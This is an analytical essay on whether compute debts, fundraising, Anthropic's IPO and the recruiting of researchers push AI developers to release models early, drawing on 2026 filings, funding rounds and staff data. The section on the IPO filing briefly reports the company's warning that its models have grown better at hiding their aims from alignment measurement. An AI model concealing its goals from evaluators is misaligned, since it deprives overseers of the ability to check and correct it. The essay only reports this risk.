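Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million on $5 billion of short-term compute and a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Without the non-cash charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

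### How much compute Anthropic has promised to buy

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to about $900 billion. They differ mainly because they cover different contracts and come from different versions of the filing. The October version left the total blank, so journalists and analysts added up the contracts themselves.

| Total | Filing date in 2026 | What it covers |
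|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | 26 October | Cloud compute from the main suppliers (Kahn) |
| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | The same, plus leases of chips (Kahn) |
| About $800 billion | 26 October | The contracts with each named supplier, added together (Parekh) |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total for all purchases and leases, including those signed after September (Rijo) |
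| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated (EconoTimes) |

The last figure is the best measure of Anthropic's total obligations, although a small part of it is not for compute. Some of the increase came from new or larger deals. In the week between the first two filings, for example, Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud service rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

The payment dates matter more than the total. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the first 12 months and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year, the company must pay an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

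Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion amounts to about $68 billion a year. If sales stopped growing, the next 12 months of payments for computing power would use up all of its revenue. But the cash it held in June would cover those payments with $61 billion to spare, not counting the proceeds of its November share sale. Anthropic therefore has little reason to rush a model's release to pay bills in the coming year.

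The company will face difficulty later, when its yearly payments rise well above its current revenue. In the filing, which Kahn quotes, it acknowledges that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. In the second quarter it spent 48 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue. To keep that ratio in a year when it spends $70.7 billion on compute, it would need about $147 billion of revenue, more than twice its third-quarter pace. Reaching that level would require several years of releasing models that customers want to buy, and releasing one of them a month early would contribute very little.

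OpenAI's $665 billion of commitments and Anthropic's $900.9 billion are each about 13 times the company's recent annualized revenue. The comparison is rough because the OpenAI figure dates from July and its payment schedule may differ considerably from Anthropic's. Although the commitments are similar relative to revenue, OpenAI seems to need cash sooner. It is burning $45 billion a year, while Anthropic's operations generated cash in the first half of 2026.

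### Paying the bill without an early release

A developer that can't pay for its compute out of current sales has several alternatives to releasing a model early, such as borrowing. A separate company used about $35 billion of debt to buy Google-designed chips, which it leases to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes the planned debt as $31 billion of safer notes and $4.5 billion of riskier ones.

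Lenders in this arrangement can rely on Broadcom's guarantee as well as Anthropic's payments, so they have less reason to care when Anthropic releases its next model. The debt spreads the cost of the chips over several years, but the lease payments become another fixed expense.

Suppliers can also provide money. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Amazon has agreed to lend money to Anthropic as Amazon delivers compute, through a loan facility that expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing. Under a related deal from April 2026, described by the investment firm InterCapital, Amazon would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more as the companies met milestones, while Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Anthropic also said that a later funding round included $15 billion from large cloud companies, $5 billion of it from Amazon. In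 effect, suppliers are funding part of what Anthropic will later pay them. They have a strong interest in keeping Anthropic in business, but they can stop investing if they lose confidence in it.

Some computing contracts can be ended early, so the buyer may owe less than the headline total. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total. According to InterCapital, either company can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. The clause also lets SpaceX take its compute elsewhere.

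Other contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use, and it would have to renegotiate those. A supplier might agree to later payments if it feared losing a customer that owed it tens of billions of dollars, but it would be less willing if other companies wanted the same chips.

Raising prices looks less promising while cheap rivals are pushing them down, and Kahn reports that Anthropic warns investors it may have to charge less. A developer with a clear lead could charge more, but it would usually need to release its new model to gain that lead.

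OpenAI could also move chips from research to paying customers, as Brockman's remarks about efficiency suggest. It spent more than half of its 2025 budget on research and development, so the move could save a lot of money but would probably weaken later models.

An early release brings in little cash compared with these sums. By the earlier rough estimate, GPT-5 added about $100 million of revenue a week. OpenAI's revenue is now about three times as large, so a similar model might add $300 million a week. Releasing it four weeks early would then add about $1.2 billion before the cost of serving customers. That would cover about ten days of OpenAI's spending at its 2026 rate.

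A very successful model could bring in more. Brockman told Deutscher that OpenAI's growth slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after GPT-5.6 launched in June, helped by new coding and office products. But the $9 billion that OpenAI was still seeking in December would cover more than two months of spending. If a new model helped persuade investors to provide that money, it would ease the cash shortage far more than four weeks of extra sales would.

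## Fundraising, share prices and the display of capability

A new model can help a developer raise money as well as win customers, and the sums from investors are much larger. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026 and $81.3 billion in November through its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. But investors don't need to use a model, so a developer may be able to impress them without releasing it.

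### How investors judge a developer

A developer knows much more about its models than its investors do, and it has a strong incentive to sound confident. The economist Michael Spence studied a similar problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot see how able a job applicant is, but more able people find it easier to earn a degree. If a degree takes so much effort that less able people don't pursue one, employers can treat it as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

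Suppose two developers each want to raise $10 billion. After the deal, the strong one will really be worth $100 billion and the weak one $40 billion. If investors can tell them apart, the strong company sells 10% of itself and the weak one 25%.

- If investors mistake the strong company for the weak one, its owners give up an extra 15% of a $100 billion company, which costs them $15 billion.
- If the weak company passes for the strong one, its owners keep an extra 15% of a $40 billion company, which is worth $6 billion to them.

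Investors can therefore rely on a signal that costs the strong company less than $15 billion and the weak company more than $6 billion. Winning customers with a new model might be such a signal. The strong company might lose $1 billion by releasing its model earlier than it would like. The weak company would have to sell an inferior model far below cost to attract the same customers, and might lose $8 billion.

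The strong company then releases early because investors would otherwise mistake it for the weak one. If a less burdensome signal would convince them equally well, the company can wait.

| Evidence, from easiest to hardest to fake | How a weak company could mislead investors | Does it need a general release? |
|---|---|---|
| Private demonstration | Rehearse tasks that suit the model, or hide human help | No |
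| Benchmark score | Choose favourable tests, or train the model on similar questions | No |
| Published result | Hide the cost, the failed attempts or the human help | No |
| Paying customers | Sell below cost | Usually, though a limited release may be enough |

The order is only approximate. An investor who brings their own tasks to a private demonstration may learn more than they would from the benchmarks a company chooses. Independent testers, who need only early access to the model, can also make a benchmark score much harder to manipulate.

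Some published results are almost impossible to fake, such as formal mathematical proofs, which anyone with the right software can check. But investors can't learn from a proof whether businesses will pay for the model that found it. They can learn that from customers' spending, although it takes time to build up, and they have to check that the sales don't just reflect discounts.

### Funding rounds and release dates

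If developers rushed releases to impress investors, major releases might cluster just before funding rounds. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* gives the amounts and valuations for most of the earlier rounds in this table.

| Date | Deal | Amount | Valuation | Last major release before it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | 7 days |
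| 31 March 2025 | OpenAI | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion | GPT-4.5, 27 February | 32 days |
| 2 September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August | 28 days |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | 7 days |
| 31 March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | GPT-5.4, 5 March | 26 days |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May | Same day |
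| 6 November 2026 | OpenAI | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 64 days |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic IPO | $81.3 billion | $1.5 trillion | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | 10 days |

Four of the eight deals came within two weeks after a major release, and all four were Anthropic's. This timing could be coincidence, because these companies release models so often that many dates fall close to a release.

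If a company releases a model every six weeks, 28 of every 42 days, or two thirds, fall within two weeks of a release. The table counts only releases that came before a deal, which reduces the share to one third. By chance alone, two or three of the eight deals would fall in that window, and four or more would do so about 26% of the time.

Anthropic has recently released models even faster than that. It made at least six major releases between 28 May and 9 November 2026, an average of one every 33 days or less.

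The count also depends on what qualifies as a major release. OpenAI added a very popular image generator to ChatGPT on 25 March 2025, six days before its funding round. Including it would raise the count to five, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time. The table lists GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI's November 2026 round because it was the company's leading model while investors were negotiating, but GPT-6.2 came out in the same month as the round.

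Even a real pattern wouldn't show that fundraising had hurried the releases. A company might instead wait for a successful release before raising money. Investors also negotiate for weeks before a company announces a deal. Those who bought into Anthropic in May had presumably agreed to invest before the public could use Opus 4.8, and the company may have announced the funding and the model on the same day for publicity.

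### What a release before a share sale could be worth

Anthropic (2026) reported run-rate revenue above $47 billion when it announced its May round, so investors valued it at about 21 times that revenue. At the IPO price, they valued it at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's November valuation was about 25 times its run-rate revenue. These similar ratios suggest that investors in both companies looked closely at revenue.

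A model that adds $100 million a week in sales adds $5.2 billion a year. For a company valued at 22 times its yearly sales, that would increase the valuation by about $114 billion, or nearly 8% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion. In an offering as large as Anthropic's, selling the same number of shares at an 8% higher price would raise about $6 billion more. Releasing the model four weeks earlier would add only $400 million in sales, so a coming share offering could be a much stronger reason to hurry than the extra sales.

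The $6 billion is probably close to an upper limit, because it assumes that investors expect the new revenue to last and had not already allowed for the model in the price they were willing to pay. Investors who know that a good model is coming next month may pay nearly as much as they would if it were already on sale. In September 2026, investors told Reuters that they expected the main developers to keep overtaking one another, so they had little reason to pay a lot for a temporary advantage.

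### Anthropic's September 2026 release

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. Six days later, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its IPO. *Exclusive-Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (Wang, Hu and Vinn, 2026) cites three unnamed sources, who said the aim was to counter OpenAI's momentum after the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

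Investors had noticed that customers were moving. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI that Ramp tracked, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. That comparison leaves out Anthropic's Opus models, so it understates the company's total share. On OpenRouter, customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years. Some potential investors were reconsidering whether Anthropic was the leading supplier to businesses. Others were less worried, because large companies take a long time to change suppliers.

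*从“减速”到“加油”！Astra两周抢占13%份额，Anthropic考虑IPO前发布新模型应战* (潘, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, went further than Reuters. It says Anthropic was considering an earlier release than it had planned, and concludes that the company put growth ahead of its statements about safety. In the Reuters report, Wang and colleagues say that Anthropic was considering a release and evaluating the model's safety as part of that decision, but not that it had moved a date forward. Anthropic declined to comment, and outsiders can't tell whether the date changed without knowing the original plan.

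The release also conflicted less directly with Amodei's essay than some of the coverage suggested. He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", which is about developing models rather than selling finished ones. Sales do pay for further development, and a strong release puts pressure on rivals. But a company could release a model it had already built and support an industry-wide slowdown without contradicting itself. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's stock market filing that it does not intend to slow down alone.

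Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, four days after the Reuters story. Reuters had not named the model under discussion, but Opus 5.5 is the obvious candidate. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as the company's first release since the call for a slowdown. Two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release. Anthropic also reports that it got the best results of any model so far on the company's automated behaviour tests and was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse.

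*Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cost 60% less per token than Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. Anthropic said the new model matched Fable 5.1 on most work. The company was undercutting its own most expensive product, which makes sense if it was worried about losing customers to OpenAI.

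Opus 5.5 must have been nearly ready when the story appeared, because four days is far too short to build and test a frontier model. It came out only 19 days after Astra, so its development almost certainly began before Astra's release. Competition and the IPO could have affected when Anthropic released the model, but they are unlikely to explain why the company built it.

The influence of investors is hard to separate from that of customers, because investors were worried about Anthropic's customers. The dates suggest that customers mattered somewhat more. Reuters had previously reported that Anthropic would start marketing its shares in mid-October at the earliest, and by 18 September the company was considering waiting until after the November elections. It could have held Opus 5.5 for several more weeks and still released it before the offering, but customers were already moving to OpenAI.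 However, an October release would have left less time for sales to recover before investors had to decide.

Investors wanted more than speed. People familiar with Anthropic's thinking told Reuters that the company was weighing the cost of releasing new models against the need to become more profitable. Rising interest rates made investors care more about when profits would arrive. Safety was also part of the company's appeal. In *Anthropic reportedly weighs a new model, outside safety auditors*, Hsiao (2026) writes that Anthropic had to show investors that Claude was competitive while also showing that the company was willing to go slower than it could.

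Fable 5.2 came out much closer to the offering. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading and 69 days after Fable 5.1 came out. The gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had been 84 days. Anthropic might have hurried the release somewhat because of the IPO, but it had also lost almost three weeks of Fable 5 sales in June, which may have disrupted its earlier schedule.

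On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman confirmed that OpenAI, by contrast, would not go public in 2026, because concerns about AI safety made it a bad time. That removed one deadline, but OpenAI still had to raise money privately.

### What changes when a developer goes public

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the range it had told investors to expect (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed at just over $97 while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

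A listed American company has to publish accounts every three months, which gives managers a reason to care about the end of each quarter. If a new model would add $300 million a week, moving its release from 1 September to 1 October would take about $1.3 billion out of the third quarter, nearly 8% of the $17 billion Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. A company can reduce this pressure by not publishing sales forecasts, since it then has no public target to miss, but analysts will still make their own.

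Anthropic also has to tell investors about serious risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in the company's filing cover threats to the business, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at hiding their aims, which may reduce its ability to measure how well they are aligned. Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

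Warnings like these may make later delays easier to defend. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), Anthropic warns investors in the filing that safety assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. Shareholders who bought after reading that would find it hard to argue that a delay had misled them.

Going public also increases the legal risk of exaggeration. In the United States, investors can sue over an important false statement in the documents for a share offering without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. A public company that staged a misleading demonstration would therefore risk expensive lawsuits. This risk makes an honest demonstration more believable, which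 could reduce the need to prove a model's quality by releasing it.

The co-founders' voting control of Anthropic protects them from shareholders who want faster releases, but it would protect them equally if they decided to hurry. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that chooses most of the board. Sharma points out that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's rules only after holding at least 10% of a certain class of votes for a year. Under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

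Sharma suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving any launch. If a model would add $300 million a week in sales, the delay would cost about $3.9 billion, or 3% of the cash Anthropic held in June 2026. Anthropic could afford such a delay, but it is less clear whether its leaders would choose it.

They still have reasons to care about the share price, because a higher price lets the company raise more money for each share it sells and makes founders' and staff members' shares more valuable. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less because of Anthropic's legal duty to the public benefit. Any such discount was too small to stop the shares from selling above the expected range.

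Anthropic announced its six-week pretraining delay after its IPO. Founder control may have made the delay possible, or it may have been easier to announce once the company had the money. The delay also came well before the next model's release, so no sales were immediately at risk. Investors might not notice a delay at that stage unless the company told them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay, raised this problem about any decision to slow the building of a model.

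### Raising money without releasing a model

Two start-ups raised billions of dollars before they had anything to sell. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said it would release nothing until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people. The company reportedly raised $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. That October it released its first product, a tool for customising existing models.

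Investors in both companies relied mainly on the founders' reputations. Sutskever and Murati had built those reputations partly at OpenAI, which had already released ChatGPT, so earlier releases may have helped them raise money for companies that had released nothing. The amounts were also small for a frontier developer, since OpenAI's 2026 rate of cash burn would use up $2 billion in about 16 days.

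Anthropic raised far more while keeping its best models from most customers. Nolan (2026) reported in May that the company expected to offer Mythos-class models to everyone in the coming weeks. By then, investors had agreed to put in $65 billion. They could see that Anthropic had stronger models in reserve, but also how much customers were already paying for its older ones.

OpenAI's experience in late 2026 is a better test of what demonstrations can achieve. Its mathematical results that year came from unreleased models. In October it refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the result came with a computer-checked proof. Such a result would be hard to fake, and investors could tell it was real without access to the model.

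OpenAI still fell far short of its fundraising target in early November, less than two weeks after publishing the refutation. Its valuation was $1.25 trillion, below the $1.4 trillion it had first sought (Ehsan, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). By 12 November it had raised a total of $15 billion, according to a CNBC figure repeated in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

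OpenAI might have raised even less without its mathematical results. Its valuation was 47% higher than in March, even though share prices were falling. But Anthropic, which had more revenue than OpenAI and burned far less cash, sold $81.3 billion of shares in the same weak market.

Demonstrations therefore seem to work best for a company whose products are already selling well, because it can show investors a better model without rushing to release it. OpenAI's revenue had stalled, and investors could not tell from a proof when growth would return. A release was not certain to help either, since GPT-6.2 had not revived growth by the end of November.

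## Recruiting and keeping researchers

Researchers choosing an employer face some of the same uncertainty as investors, because they have to guess which company will do well over the next few years. One common argument holds that this pushes developers to release models quickly:

1. A small number of researchers have a large effect on how good a company's models are.
2. Those researchers care about other things besides pay.
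3. Public success attracts them.
4. A developer that hides its best work will therefore lose them to its rivals.

The conclusion is weaker than the claims leading up to it, because a company's own staff can use its models before the public does, and the company can have public success without a general release.

### Why companies compete for a few people

Companies pay as if a few researchers matter a great deal. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. After adjusting for inflation, top-1% earnings rose from $595,000 a year in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021 in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 at universities.

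A departure can also help a competitor. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tracked AI workers as they moved among more than 16,000 American companies and found that firms benefit substantially from other firms' investments in AI. A researcher who has trained a frontier model knows which expensive experiments failed, so a new employer can avoid repeating them.

Staff have even more power when they act together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Many employees had posted the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Mowshowitz adapts it as a heading, "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", in his commentary on Anthropic's prospectus. Most technology companies warn investors that they depend on key staff, so such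 a warning is weak evidence about release dates.

### What scientists will pay to publish

The best-known evidence that researchers accept lower pay for other benefits comes from biology. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) studied how much salary scientists give up to work for an employer that lets them publish. Comparing the salaries of different scientists can mislead, because the most able may get both higher pay and more freedom.

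Suppose an exceptional biologist has two offers: $80,000 from a company that forbids publication and $60,000 from one that allows it. A less sought-after biologist is offered $60,000 by a company that forbids publication and $45,000 by one that allows it. Publishing would cost each of them a quarter of their pay. But if the first biologist takes the job that allows publication and the second takes the job that forbids it, both earn $60,000, and anyone comparing only their salaries would conclude that publishing costs nothing.

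Stern avoided this problem by comparing offers made to the same person. In 1998 and 1999 he surveyed biologists who were looking for permanent research jobs, and 66 of them had received more than one offer, for a total of 166. In simplified form, he estimated:

ln(salary) = *a* + *b* × *P*

The term *a* differs for each person and accounts for anything that raises or lowers all of that person's offers. *P* is 1 if the job allows publication and 0 if it doesn't. Stern found that *b* was a negligible 0.03 when he ignored differences between people, but −0.27 when he compared offers made to the same person, which means that jobs allowing publication paid about 24% less.

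The estimate is not very precise. More than 90% of the offers allowed publication, and the salary analysis used only 123 offers, so at most about a dozen of those forbade publication. The effect was also smaller, and only marginally significant, when Stern left out university jobs.

Later surveys found that scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering about hypothetical jobs. Over a third of those most likely to work in industrial research would give up publishing for no extra pay, while some would not give it up for almost any salary. Candidates from top institutions, and those who thought themselves especially able, wanted more money to give it up. Frontier developers mostly want to hire people like these, so the average pay premium may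 understate what they must offer if they keep research secret.

Some scientists want to publish because it helps their careers. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years.

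None of this measures how much researchers value the release of a model. A paper explains a method and credits its authors by name, while a release gives customers a product and often reveals little about how it works. OpenAI published mathematical results in 2026 from models it had not released, and companies regularly release models without explaining how they trained them.

A company can also publish selectively. Ahmed used 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million publications to study American AI companies in *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*. The companies published more when they were recruiting, but chose papers with less commercial value. A developer could therefore satisfy many researchers' wish to publish while keeping its best methods and model to itself.

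### What a general release gives researchers

| What a researcher may want | Does a general release provide it? |
|---|---|
| Publication and personal credit | Not usually, although having worked on a famous model helps a career |
| People using their work | Yes, and no substitute reaches as many people |
| A rising share price | Partly, if the model sells well or impresses investors |
| Compute for experiments | It can pay for more later, but serving customers uses up chips now |
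| Excellent colleagues | Only indirectly, if success attracts them |
| A mission they believe in | It depends on whether they think wide access does good or harm |

Noam Shazeer is the best example of a researcher leaving a company because he wanted people to use his work. Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind modern language models, helped build a chatbot at Google that the company declined to release. He left in 2021 and co-founded Character.AI, which soon released its own chatbot. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back. Withholding good work can clearly be expensive, but Google had refused to release the chatbot for more than a year, which is very different from spending another month on tests.

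Shares can also tempt researchers to move. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that a stock market listing could let employees sell shares they have earned. By the earlier estimate, a model that adds $100 million a week in sales might raise Anthropic's valuation by at most 8%. A researcher with $5 million of shares would gain up to $400,000. But delaying the model's release by four weeks would mostly postpone that gain, unless the researcher planned to sell shares during those weeks or a rival took the model's sales.

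### Meta and xAI after disappointing models

Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Many developers found the models less capable than Meta's test scores had suggested. That summer Meta began a hiring drive for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. According to OODA Loop, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often made personal offers to leading researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Sam Altman said some of his staff had been offered $100 million signing bonuses. Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached.

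Meta could still hire researchers after releasing the weak Llama 4 models, but it had to pay them a lot. Releasing the models sooner would not have helped, since the release showed outsiders how weak they were. A company that wants to impress recruits may do better to wait until it has a strong model.

At Elon Musk's company xAI, it is harder to tell whether weak products drove people away or departures weakened the products. In March 2026, the month after SpaceX bought xAI, Musk wrote that it "was not built right first time around", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). He also admitted that its programming tools could not compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web (2026) suggests that researchers had little reason to stay and rebuild a failed product when competitors would pay them so well. In TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says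 xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026), LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, says the reverse, that xAI is a failure because its founding team left.

The Information reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers had left since the takeover, in addition to every co-founder except Musk. That total includes people the company laid off or fired, so it overstates how many chose to leave. In November, about 60 more people who worked on its image and video generator lost their jobs, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

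Secrecy cannot explain these departures, because xAI had released its models to the public. The company also kept producing reasonably good models, including Grok 4.5, which came out after the co-founders had left. So losing famous researchers is not always disastrous, at least for a company with plenty of money and chips. In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the programming start-up Cursor. Musk told Cursor's staff that his AI unit had fallen behind, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*.

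### Publication rules and departures at Google DeepMind

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, found it harder to publish their work as DeepMind put more effort into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine DeepMind publishing the 2017 transformer paper now. That paper introduced the design Shazeer had helped invent. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report.

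The security researcher Nicholas Carlini had left DeepMind for Anthropic shortly before. In *Career update*, he praises his colleagues and managers at DeepMind but says its leadership had made his research difficult. He writes that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". His complaint was about publishing papers, so releasing Google's Gemini models faster would not have resolved it.

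Faster releases were part of what made some researchers hard to keep. Nolan (2026) interviewed five current and former employees for *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, and they mentioned the pay and shares offered by rivals, low morale and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

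That frustration gives some support to the idea that public success matters. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 Google's models were not competitive with the best American ones. But the staff who were unhappy about falling behind needed better models rather than earlier releases of existing ones.

### Which companies keep their staff

Nolan also reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people in these jobs for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, that had fallen to two. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 for each departure, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta three.

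These ratios depend heavily on how fast a company is growing. Zeki puts average annual growth in research and engineering staff at 27% for DeepMind and 152% for Anthropic. If two companies with those growth rates each start with 1,000 people and lose 100 in a year:

- The slower-growing company hires 370 people, or 3.7 for each departure.
- The faster-growing company hires 1,620 people, or 16.2 for each departure.

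Staff at the two companies are equally likely to leave, yet the faster-growing one looks more than four times as attractive. Growth partly reflects how attractive a company is, but also how much money it has for hiring.

The figures for particular specialities can mislead too. Specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months, but only 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan calls this a net loss, but if DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it would gain about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost.

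Retention rates avoid some of these problems. The venture capital firm SignalFire tracks professional careers, and its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) is the source of widely quoted figures for employees hired between 2021 and early 2023. Two years after joining, 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures cover all kinds of employees, not just researchers, and Meta's covers the whole company. Noncompete agreements may have raised DeepMind's figure. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that could keep some staff out of the industry for up to a year if they left.

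Anthropic did not offer Claude to customers until March 2023, so almost everyone in its group joined before it had a product. The figure shows that a developer can recruit people before it has released anything and then keep them. It does not show whether they would have tolerated permanent secrecy, because Anthropic did release models during the period in which they stayed.

SignalFire's research found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way (Fortune, 2025). For moves from DeepMind to Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to one. SignalFire expected some of the DeepMind imbalance, because DeepMind was larger and had many long-serving staff.

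More recent moves also suggest that researchers will join a company that restricts access to its best model. A quarter of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, even though it limited access to Mythos, its best model. They included John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold. However, Anthropic was only partly secretive, since it also had successful public products at the time.

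Some of DeepMind's best-known researchers left to start companies that had no products. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence and raised $1.1 billion. Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, started Discovery Loop with three colleagues. Past public success helped these founders, as it had helped Sutskever and Murati, but much of their success was in published research.

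### Staff who want their employers to slow down

Some researchers leave because they think companies are moving too fast. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week of each other in February 2026.

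Anthropic lost another researcher, Coxon, that September. He warned that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. *The State of AI* adds that he had joined only that year, because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He thought its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. A company that attracts staff through a reputation for caution may lose them if it seems to abandon that caution.

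The largest protest was *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed when it appeared in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. More than 1,200 had signed by the time Axios published *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If all of them were among the 20,900 people in Zeki's data, they would make up about 6% of that group.

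Like Amodei's September essay, the letter was about developing models, not releasing finished ones, and the signatories did not threaten to resign. They accepted that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, so the letter was not simply a revolt against management, but it shows that many employees would accept a slower pace if rivals slowed down too.

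### How this pressure compares with money

Most researchers seem willing to give up some openness for enough pay. Akcigit and colleagues found that academics who moved permanently to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year, while their earnings rose by 63% relative to similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. The movers may also have wanted compute or different work, so the extra pay doesn't show how much money it takes for researchers to accept publishing less.

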